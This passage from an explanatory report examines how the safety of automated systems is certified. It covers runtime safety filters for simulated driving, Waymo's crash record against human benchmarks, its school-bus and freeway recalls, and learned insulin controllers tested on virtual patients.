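The monitor can also be a neural network. Tabbara and colleagues trained such safety filters for the simulated overtaking task described earlier. For any state, a filter estimates the smallest safety margin the car would have from then on if it switched to evasive driving. At each step, the filter predicts where the ordinary driving program's next command would put the car. If the estimated margin there is zero or less, the filter takes over and steers the car.

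The filters often overestimated the margins. The researchers therefore compared the estimates with the margins that evasive driving achieved from 10,000 simulated states, and used conformal prediction to decide how much to subtract from each filter's estimates. The worst of the five filters needed a deduction nearly three times as large as the best one did.

Without a filter, the car hit another vehicle or left the road in 23 of 50 runs (46%). Using one of the five filters alone reduced this to about 8% on average. Combining all five, so that the filter with the highest corrected estimate takes over, led to two violations in 50 runs (4%). The combination did not beat the best single filter, but developers can use it without knowing in advance which filter is best.

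To turn such counts into a certificate, Tabbara and colleagues prove a result for N independent runs of the finished system, k of which end in a violation. They describe the true probability of a safe run with the distribution

Beta(N − k, k + 1).

A beta distribution spreads probability over the values between 0 and 1, and this one narrows as the number of runs grows. For two violations in 50 runs it is Beta(48, 3), which has a mean of 94.1% and 5% of its weight below 87.9%. The violation rate is therefore at most about 12.1%, with 95% confidence. With 40 violations in 1,000 runs, the same 4% rate, the limit would fall to about 5.2%. The standard exact method for counted failures gives the same limits, so the certificate is as strong as the number of runs allows.

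It also applies only to the simulated task. The other two vehicles keep a constant speed and never react to the car, and the filter receives every vehicle's exact position and speed. On a real road, the filter would have to get these from sensors.

### Checking assumptions during the drive

A monitor can also check whether the assumptions behind a certificate still hold. For Ruchkin and colleagues' underwater vehicle, a monitor can compare the actual motion with the model's prediction, so a strong current shows up as a growing difference. Errors in the vehicle's distance estimates are harder to detect, because the monitor would need to know the true distance.

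An RSS car faces the same difference between assumptions it can test and those it can't:

| Assumption | Possible check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The car can brake at 4 m/s² | Brake briefly from time to time | An icy patch further ahead |
| The front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most | Measure how hard it brakes | The first harder stop, when it is too late |
| The car responds within 0.5 seconds | Time each round of computation | A front car that the sensors notice late |
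| The measured gap is right | Compare two sensors | An error that affects both |

Koopman and colleagues suggest braking briefly as a test. Gentle braking shows that the brakes work, but it reveals little about how much grip is available for an emergency stop.

Koopman and colleagues also propose dividing the operating domain into many small parts, such as dry, flat motorway at 54 to 56 mph, or hills with patches of ice. Each part has its own worst-case values and its own proof. While driving, the car estimates which part it is in and uses the matching distance. It can switch early on indirect signs, such as by slowing down before a bridge in near-freezing weather, because bridges freeze first, or when a ball rolls into the street, because a child may follow. The proofs then hold without any probabilities, and the only uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right part. They left the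 mathematics of that choice to future work, so their proposal does not yet give an overall failure probability.

### Monitors that share the driver's sensors

A monitor cannot react to objects that its sensors or perception software miss. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a recorded drive in which a detector missed a car ahead in the same lane for 38 frames. A gentle lane change would have avoided the car, but braking alone would have required a deceleration of 10 m/s² or more. An RSS monitor that used this detector would have had no front car to enter into its formula, so it would not have overridden the planner.

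Certified control does better here because it requires evidence that the road is clear. In the hallway where Ivanov and colleagues tested their car, some laser beams returned nothing from reflective surfaces. Under certified control, a missing reading like this counts against the proposed action. But a mirror-like surface could deflect a beam towards something further away. The lidar unit would then sign a false distance, and the monitor would accept it. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the safety of their design still depends on the sensors.

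Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on at least two independent systems to detect each object. Their target is one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the human rate they cite. Testing this directly would take around a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, but they estimate that redundant sensing reduces the data needed to about 100,000 hours. For example, if two independent systems each have a dangerous failure in one hour out of 32,000, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that each system meets this failure rate takes about 95,000 hours without a dangerous failure.

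The saving depends on the two systems failing independently, but fog or heavy rain can impair several sensors at once. If one in a hundred of the first system's failures coincided with a failure of the second, the two would fail together more than 300 times as often as the target allows.

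## Waymo's crash record over 271 million driverless miles

The certificates so far rest on mathematical models, simulators and small test vehicles. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has a record of real crashes on public roads. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes a comparison of the taxis' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. The latest figures available in late November 2026 ran through June.

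| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury, pedestrian involved | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, cyclist involved | 65 | 9 | −86% |

The counts include all crashes, regardless of who was at fault. Of the 183 injury crashes, 88 were rear-end collisions, only 48% fewer than expected. There were 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 expected.

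Waymo's page gives percentages and differences for the first three rows, and the counts are calculated from them. A 94.82% reduction and 55 fewer serious crashes together imply 3 crashes, against about 58 expected. The city results also imply 3 serious crashes, with one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco.

### The interval around three crashes

With only three serious crashes, luck could have made the record look better or worse than the fleet's underlying rate. The Poisson distribution describes how counts of rare, independent events vary. If the average number of serious crashes over this many miles is m, the chance of seeing three or fewer is

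e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6).

This chance falls to 2.5% at m = 8.77, the upper limit of the exact 95% interval. The lower limit is 0.62, where the chance of seeing three or more is 2.5%. Compared with the expected 58, these limits correspond to reductions of 85% and 99%. Stated as a certificate, the upper limit is an average of at most one serious crash per 31 million miles, compared with about one per 4.7 million for human drivers.

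The more familiar normal approximation would give 3 ± 1.96 × √3, or −0.4 to 6.4, and a negative number of crashes is impossible.

Waymo uses the police report to decide whether a crash was serious, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. If three of these unknown cases later turned out to be serious, the count of serious crashes would rise from three to six, and the guaranteed reduction would drop from 85% to 77%.

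The calculation also treats the human benchmark as exact. Waymo's own intervals allow for chance variation in the human data, but this makes almost no difference because human drivers cover billions of miles. A systematic error in the benchmark would matter more, but it would have to be large to explain the gap, because the expected 58 crashes are 6.6 times the upper limit for Waymo.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

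Waymo's crash data come from reports that the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires under its Standing General Order. The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers include only passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways.

The human benchmarks count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's record counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so a fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would have a rate of 3.3. Comparing that rate with 1.9 would make the fleet look much more dangerous than it is.

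The benchmark also depends on where in a city people drive. Suppose human drivers have four crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 1.6. If the taxis do 70% of their driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 3.1, the crash rate human drivers would have with that mix of streets. Waymo (2025) says it began reweighting the benchmark this way in October 2024. Before that, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) used 5.82 injury crashes per million miles for San Francisco, and the current figure is 6.71. Reweighting probably explains much of the increase, although the service area has also changed. Waymo can't adjust for time of day in the same way, because the mileage data are annual averages.

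NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to police, so Waymo divides the recorded injury crash rate for human drivers by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. NHTSA's estimate is national, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may differ between cities. Waymo doesn't correct the human benchmarks for serious injury and airbag crashes. If people leave some of those crashes unreported, Waymo's advantage in those categories is larger than published.

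### An independent count by the insurance institute

Kusano and all co-authors worked for Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, did its own comparison with a different method (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). *Rise of the machines* used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, when companies still had to report even trivial contact. In one reported case, a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

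The researchers removed minor crashes from the automated-vehicle data instead of adding unreported crashes to the human data. They merged 1,692 records into 977 separate incidents and excluded about a quarter, such as those on private property or under manual control. That left 736 incidents across all companies. They judged from each written description whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company branding. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents (22%), 64 of which involved a Waymo car without a human driver.

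| Area | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

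The 95% interval for the overall reduction runs from 60% to 75%. The injury crash rate was 81% lower than the human rate, close to Waymo's own figure. The Austin result is almost uninformative, because two crashes are compatible with anything from an 87% reduction to nearly four times the human rate.

Waymo's reduction in San Francisco looks small mainly because of the benchmark. Waymo drove roughly within San Francisco County, but the institute's human figures cover the whole urban area, including Oakland and many suburbs. Kusano and colleagues give a police-reported crash rate of 5.86 for the county alone. Compared with that rate, Waymo's 1.56 would be a 73% reduction instead of 35%. The two benchmarks cover somewhat different years, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

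The study's main weakness is that the companies wrote the crash descriptions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to read similar reports from all operators. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model identified only seven of these crashes from the text. Human readers may do better, but they work from the same wording.

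Teoh and colleagues complain that studies like this one take too long to keep up with growing fleets. The federal database can contain several records of the same crash, and companies can redact the entire description of a crash. Its injury scale also differs from the one police use. The biggest gap is mileage, which companies don't have to report. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate its crash rate. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), IIHS president David Harkey calls Waymo's cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" but considers the data system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

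### Why there is no separate figure for deaths

Waymo includes deaths in its "serious injury or death" category but doesn't report them separately. It says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study by the research organisation RAND, starts from the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure formula, an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of this, but a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million, and Waymo's page doesn't state how many of the three serious crashes were fatal.

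Showing an *improvement* takes far more. If H is the human death rate and λ the fleet's true rate, the number of miles needed is approximately

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))².

The 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For a fleet with 20% fewer deaths, n is about 11 billion miles, or 5 billion with a 50% chance of detection. For a 5% improvement, again with an 80% chance of detection, n rises to 215 billion miles because H − λ is smaller and is squared in the denominator.

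The formula uses the normal approximation, which is unreliable when deaths are very rare. For an 80% improvement, it gives 177 million miles, less than the 275 million that a fleet with no deaths would need just to show parity. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and others for using this approximation and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes.

The institute's data allow a rough estimate for Waymo's own cities. Human drivers there were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is about twice RAND's rate, partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At that rate, Waymo would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles, and the exact Poisson test would find a significant reduction only if it had one or none. A fleet with half the human rate would have so few only 20% of the time, and a fleet with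 an 80% lower rate about two thirds of the time. Waymo is therefore right that a test now could easily miss a real benefit, although a very low count would already be informative.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove safety by test driving before releasing their cars. Their hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo reported in an earlier release that it was driving over four million miles a week. At that pace, it would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months, but the 11 billion miles would still take more than 50 years.

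RAND's calculation also assumes that nothing is known about the car except its mileage. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argues that this is unrealistic, because no company would put a car on the road without earlier evidence that it was safe. The contributor researches how much the miles add to that evidence.

### Average drivers and empty cars

The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* argues that beating that average is not much of an achievement. Waymo replies that its comparison measures what happens when its cars replace the driving people actually do, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

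A calculation that is deliberately harsh on Waymo shows roughly how much this matters. Kalra and Paddock cite figures that link 41% of fatal crashes to alcohol, 10% to distraction and 2.5% to fatigue. If the same shares applied to serious crashes, with no overlap, removing all of these crashes from the benchmark but none of the miles would leave about 27 of the expected 58. Waymo's upper limit of 8.8 would still be 67% lower, even though its count includes any crashes that drunk drivers caused.

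Waymo's advantage is also slightly smaller when its cars are compared with newer cars. A study cited by Waymo, covering insurance claims over 25 million miles, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than recent models. There are no comparable public data for taxi and ride-hailing drivers, who may be the most natural comparison.

A more technical objection is that many of the taxis are empty, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person who can be hurt. In the institute's study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody on board. Jang compared crashes of driverless cars from several companies with human drivers' crashes. Someone was hurt in 66% of the human drivers' crashes and 28% of the driverless cars' crashes. Among driverless cars with passengers on board, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the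 gap between 66% and 28%.

This matters for the injury figures, but Waymo has a good reply in its airbag data. The airbags in its cars open whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag opened fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes.

Waymo's mileage total also includes miles driven without passengers. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that these make up nearly half of its miles in California. If that were true everywhere, dividing the injury crashes by only the miles with passengers would roughly double Waymo's rate, putting it about 64% below the benchmark instead of 82%.

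Crash counts also leave out dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. Streetsblog mentions cars that blocked emergency vehicles or passed school buses. The school bus problem led to a recall.

### Old software and remote staff

The 271 million miles combine many versions of the software. Waymo argues that most of the miles are recent and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part. The first point is correct, since more than 80% of the miles date from 2025 and 2026. The Poisson interval remains valid when the crash rate changes over time, but it then describes the average rate over all versions and doesn't show how safe the current version is.

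If the whole fleet switched to new software, it would have to drive 14 million miles without a serious crash, which would take about three and a half weeks, to show with 95% confidence that the new version's serious-crash rate was below the human rate. Detecting that the new version is worse than the old one would take longer. If serious crashes became five times as frequent as with the old version, there would still be a 46% chance of seeing none in 14 million miles. Less serious crashes are more common, so they would give an earlier warning if the new fault caused them too.

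For this reason, Waymo decides whether to release an update based on simulation and other tests, and uses the crash record only afterward to check those tests. Kusano and colleagues state that a crash rate below the human average does not by itself show that the remaining risk is reasonable.

The crash record also reflects the work of remote employees. A car can request information from them when it meets a confusing situation. Waymo says that the software still does the driving and that an outside audit found the programme in line with industry practice. The crash figures are valid however much the staff contribute, but they describe software, cars and staff working together, so they are weaker evidence for a service with fewer staff per car or slower answers. The federal data don't show how much the staff contribute, because they don't distinguish between advising a car and steering it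 remotely.

### New cities, snow and freeways

The reduction in injury crashes relative to the human benchmark ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Most of this variation comes from differences in the human benchmark, which ranges from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate is between 0.52 and 0.86 in all five areas, so it is probably a better guide than the percentage to how Waymo would perform in a similar new city. Waymo's advantage would be smaller in a city where human drivers crash less often.

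Waymo also needs time to build up a crash record in each new city. In Atlanta, it had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo does not yet operate.

None of the five areas gets much snow, so neither the taxis' record nor the human benchmark covers driving in snow. In the period that Kusano and colleagues studied, the service did not operate in heavy rain, thick fog or blowing sand, whereas the benchmark includes crashes in such weather. This gives Waymo an advantage, but probably a small one. In the institute's data, only 5% of the human crashes happened on wet roads, compared with 3% of Waymo's.

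A larger gap is that both the institute and Waymo leave freeways out of the comparison. Freeway crashes made up 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the institute's data. Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical result and plans to report them separately when it has more.

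## School buses and closed lanes: failures inside a good crash record

A Waymo taxi that drives past a school bus while children are getting off does not appear in the company's crash record unless it hits something. Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a folding stop sign on the bus's left side. Starting in September 2025, Waymo's taxis repeatedly broke this rule, and in 2026 they also drove into closed freeway lanes.

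### Atlanta, Austin and the December 2025 recall

On 22 September 2025, a school bus in Atlanta was stopped with its lights flashing and its stop arm out. A driverless Waymo taxi approached from a side street on the bus's right and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the children getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) rates the likelihood of similar earlier incidents as high, partly because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week.

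Waymo later explained the failures in its recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The taxis have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In mid-September, Waymo broadly rolled out an update that changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, a taxi waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on to make room. The features were older and had not caused this behaviour before, so no number of miles driven with earlier versions could have revealed the fault.

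Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while examining why taxis were passing school buses more often. The company installed a fix on all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, so the recall it filed on 10 December did not change how they drove. The recall covers all 3,067 vehicles that had the faulty software, whether or not they had passed a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

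By then, the Austin school district had documented 19 violations. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's letter, which dates five of them after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place. In one violation, the taxi drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Waymo did not finish installing the correction until 17 November, so some taxis in those five cases may not have had it.

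The district asked Waymo to keep its taxis off the road during pick-up and drop-off times. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, Waymo declined and said it believed the update had made its taxis better than human drivers in this situation. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, also cited a record of 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. That figure is relevant because some riders would otherwise have travelled with human drivers. But it covers all streets at all hours, so it is weak evidence of how safe the taxis are when children cross in front of a bus.

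### A wrong answer from a remote worker

The violations continued. By late January 2026, the Austin district had documented 23 (Education Week, 2026), and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, had opened its own investigation.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one incident. On the morning of 12 January, a bus in Austin stopped to pick up students on an undivided road. An empty oncoming Waymo taxi was the first vehicle to stop. Its software sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

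According to this account, the November correction addressed a different problem from the one in January. The taxis in the autumn had driven on because the software calculated that they were blocking the bus, whereas the taxi in January was waiting correctly until a person gave it the wrong answer.

Remote workers' errors can use up a safety allowance even if they are uncommon. Suppose the software asks for help at 5% of stopped school buses and the workers answer 2% of those questions wrongly. The taxis will then pass 1 stopped bus in 1,000, even if the software makes no mistakes. A stricter design could keep the taxi waiting unless the software and the worker both find that the signals are off. Some taxis would then wait behind parked buses and hold up traffic, the kind of obstruction the priority-vehicle features are meant to prevent.

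NHTSA had already asked in December 2025 what criteria the software or a remote worker uses to let a taxi proceed. The request, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), defines the system under investigation as everything that contributes to the driving, "on or off the vehicle".

Human drivers did no better at that bus stop. The NTSB counted six vehicles that passed the bus. Four went by while the taxi was waiting, then the taxi passed, and one more followed it. Waymo's cars may therefore be better than human drivers, as the company claims, and still commit many violations.

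### A federal review of the correction

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to assess whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles and replaces the first investigation. In the filing, NHTSA reported that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when every vehicle had the correction (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). NHTSA keeps the total confidential. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

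The correction could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose NHTSA had found 10 incidents in the nine weeks before 17 November and 15 in the 30 school weeks afterwards. Most incidents would have come after the correction, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 1.1 to 0.5. The fleet was also growing, so the rate per bus encountered would have fallen further. Still, if the correction had removed the only cause, almost no incidents should have followed it.

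### Closed freeway lanes

The construction-zone failures also recurred after Waymo responded to them. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo taxi in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and entered a construction zone. Five more such events occurred on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet responds to planned closures. On 18 May, seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones along a closed lane, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

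In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explains that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The company decided on a recall in June and began installing new software on 16 June. The update made the software better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority and made taxis slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also let remote workers do more for a taxi that had entered such a zone. The company began returning to freeways on 25 June.

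In the autumn, taxis entered closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites the later recall documents, which list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo said none caused a collision or injury. A day after three taxis drove into an active construction zone, another tried to overtake police who were slowing freeway traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

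California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. The state's motor vehicle department called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active work zones. Waymo stopped freeway trips in the rest of the country. Within days, it issued two recalls (Sinkewicz, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, 2026). One concerned closed lanes, and the other concerned taxis that stopped for a police officer's hand signals but did not stay stopped.

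Waymo had also filed a recall in May over flooded roads, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The vehicle numbers below come from the recall filings and mostly reflect how many taxis Waymo had at the time.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the taxis did | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped or slowed, then drove on | Software update before the filing |
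| Flooded lanes, May 2026 | 3,791 | On faster roads, could slow down without stopping | Interim remedy |
| Freeway construction, June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered construction zones at speed | Freeway restrictions, then a software update |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes again | No freeway trips |
| Police hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | Stopped, then drove on | Software update before the filing |

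The closed-lane recall still had no final fix at the end of November, according to *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026). Even so, keeping the taxis off freeways is the most dependable remedy in the table, because a taxi that never uses a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane, whatever is wrong with its software. The Austin district had asked for a similar restriction of the operating domain around school hours.

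### Why the crash record hides these failures

Waymo's published comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so the closed-lane incidents, which happened there, could not have affected it even if they had caused crashes. The school-bus violations happened on roads the comparison covers, but they are too few, and too rarely end in a crash, to show up in its results.

Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentions six violations in Atlanta, which bring the total to 29 when added to Austin's 23. If one in ten of these had injured a child, which would be a terrible rate, they would add about three injury crashes to the 183 in Waymo's record. Chance alone typically moves a count of that size by about 14 in either direction. Waymo's injury rate would still be about 82% below the human benchmark.

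A more useful measure is the number of violations per stopped school bus that the taxis encountered. Nineteen violations would be about 1 in 100 if Waymo's taxis in Austin met 2,000 stopped buses, or about 1 in 1,000 if they met 20,000. In a letter, NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped buses each vehicle had encountered, but the recall report gives only the citations. Comparing the taxis with human drivers would require the same information about humans, and cameras that record only the drivers who fail to stop do not provide it.

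The number of known violations also depends on whether a district's buses have cameras. Austin's district has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024, according to School Transportation News. In a district without cameras, a violation might become known only if a bystander filmed it or Waymo found it in its own data.

Failures of this kind also come in groups, because every taxi runs much the same software. The 13 construction-zone events listed in Waymo's June recall happened on only three days. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver may well read it correctly, but the next Waymo taxi is likely to make the same mistake.

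### How many buses would show that a correction worked?

By the zero-failure test, 2,995 independent encounters without a violation would show, with 95% confidence, that the taxis pass fewer than 1 in 1,000 stopped school buses. With five violations, the same conclusion would require about 10,500 encounters.

Waymo could collect this evidence in one school week if each of the 3,067 recalled taxis met one stopped bus a week. But at a rate of 1 violation in 1,000 encounters, the fleet would still commit about three violations a week. To show that the fleet commits fewer than one violation in a 36-week school year, Waymo would need about 330,000 encounters without a violation, which would take three school years at that pace.

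Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March is harder to interpret because the period includes the summer holidays and some violations never lead to a citation. Bot Mutiny notes that NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from the Austin district, which documented 19 violations. The two figures may cover different periods, but if only 8 in 19 violations led to a citation, Waymo would need about 7,100 encounters without a citation, instead of 2,995, to support the 1-in-1,000 claim.

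Encounters at one school are also not independent. The same buses stop at the same places and times of day, on the same roads and often in similar light. A taxi that waits correctly at a stop on Monday will probably do so on Tuesday, so the second success adds little evidence, as with test trips that repeat the same routes. In the extreme case, where repeat encounters at a stop add no evidence, about 3,000 encounters without a failure at 30 stops would count as only 30 observations, enough to rule out failure rates above about 9.5%.

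A rule from survey statistics gives a rough answer for less extreme cases. If taxis meet a bus m times at each stop, and the outcomes at one stop have a correlation of r, the required number of encounters grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1) × r.

With 100 encounters per stop and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 10.9, so Waymo would need about 33,000 encounters instead of 2,995. The factor falls to 1 if there is only one encounter at each stop. A few thousand encounters spread over many stops and cities are therefore better evidence than the same number outside a few schools.

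## Insulin dosing by learned controllers in virtual patients

Developers first test insulin controllers on virtual patients, because it would be irresponsible to let an untested controller dose thousands of people just to count how often their blood sugar falls dangerously low. Waymo, by contrast, can count how often its taxis pass a stopped school bus because the taxis are already on the road. Each virtual patient is a set of equations and parameters that simulates one person's response to food and insulin. A computer simulates a day of closed-loop control in under two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology*.

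### Insulin cannot be withdrawn

An insulin pump cannot remove insulin that is already under the skin. De Farias and Bessa (2022) point out in *Intelligent Control with Artificial Neural Networks for Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* that the controller therefore cannot counteract an overdose. It can only stop the pump, and the patient usually has to eat something. An untreated overdose can lead to confusion, seizures, coma and death.

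The patient model in their study can be used to estimate how long a dosing mistake lasts. Insulin passes from under the skin into the blood and then takes effect on glucose, with average time constants of 49, 47 and about 94 minutes for the three stages. If the pump stops after a long period at a constant rate, the insulin effect in this model is still at 92% of its old level after one hour and at 69% after two. A rule that stops the pump once glucose is low therefore does little for the next hour. The controller has to act well before glucose gets low, often without knowing whether the person is about to eat or go for a run.

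### What a virtual patient consists of

Most studies use the UVA/Padova simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padova, or a copy of it. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator*, describe its equations. The central one keeps account of the glucose in the blood:

change in blood glucose = supply from the liver + absorption from the gut − use by the brain and red blood cells − loss through the kidneys − net flow into other tissues

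Other equations describe how a meal moves through the stomach and gut, and how insulin moves from under the skin into the blood. Insulin makes the liver release less glucose and the tissues use more. All virtual patients share these equations and differ only in their parameters, such as insulin sensitivity.

The 2008 version has 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. The developers drew each patient's parameters at random from a distribution that describes how the parameters vary together. At the time, they had a reliable distribution only for adults without diabetes. They kept its spread and changed some averages. For example, they raised the liver's glucose production for people with diabetes and raised insulin sensitivity for children.

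For the 2013 version, they also discarded virtual patients they considered implausible, including any whose glucose would settle at 300 mg/dL or less without insulin and any whose combination of parameters was beyond the 95th percentile of distance from the average. This removes impossible patients, but it can also exclude patients who resemble unusual real people. A controller that fails only on such people could therefore pass every test in the simulator.

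In 2008, the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of certain insulin treatments, including closed-loop algorithms. Developers stopped using animals to design these algorithms, according to *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes*, but they still need human trials.

The FDA's acceptance is also narrower than many studies suggest. Dalla Man and colleagues state that it covers the 2008 and 2013 versions for a single meal only. Users can simulate several meals, but the results "would not be realistic" because a patient's parameters never change, so the same meal produces the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018), in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*, presented a version that reproduces changes within a day, including the rise in glucose at night, and extended the simulator's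 range of validity to one day.

### A reinforcement-learning controller with safety rules

Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025), in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, trained neural networks in Simglucose, an open-source copy of the simulator with 30 patients. Every three minutes, the network reads the last hour of glucose values and chooses an insulin dose. The patient doesn't have to announce meals.

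The first safety measure is in the training reward, which is highest when glucose is near 112.5 mg/dL, the researchers' ideal value. The reward drops by half when glucose leaves the range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, and to zero when glucose falls below 50 mg/dL.

The second is a fixed rule that adjusts the dose after the network has chosen it. If G is the latest reading and P the one before, the rule multiplies the dose by

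(G / 112.5) × (G / P)².

The safety rule also reduces doses at night and stops insulin when glucose is below 80. It multiplies the dose by 0.81 when a reading of 100 follows one of 105, and by 1.87 when 200 follows 195, so it can nearly double a dose. Neither the rule nor the network receives past doses, so neither has direct information about insulin that has not yet acted.

Zhao and colleagues tested the controller for ten days on each of the 30 patients, varying meal sizes by up to 20% and meal times by up to half an hour. The table gives medians for the first two measures. The results for the earlier learned controller come from another study.

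| Controller | Meals announced | Time at 70–180 mg/dL | Time below 70 | Time below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' networks | No | 87.5% | 0.75% | None |
| Conventional controller (PID) | Yes | 76.5% | 2.87% | 0.31% |
| Earlier learned controller (SAC) | No | 72.7% | 0.73% | Not reported |

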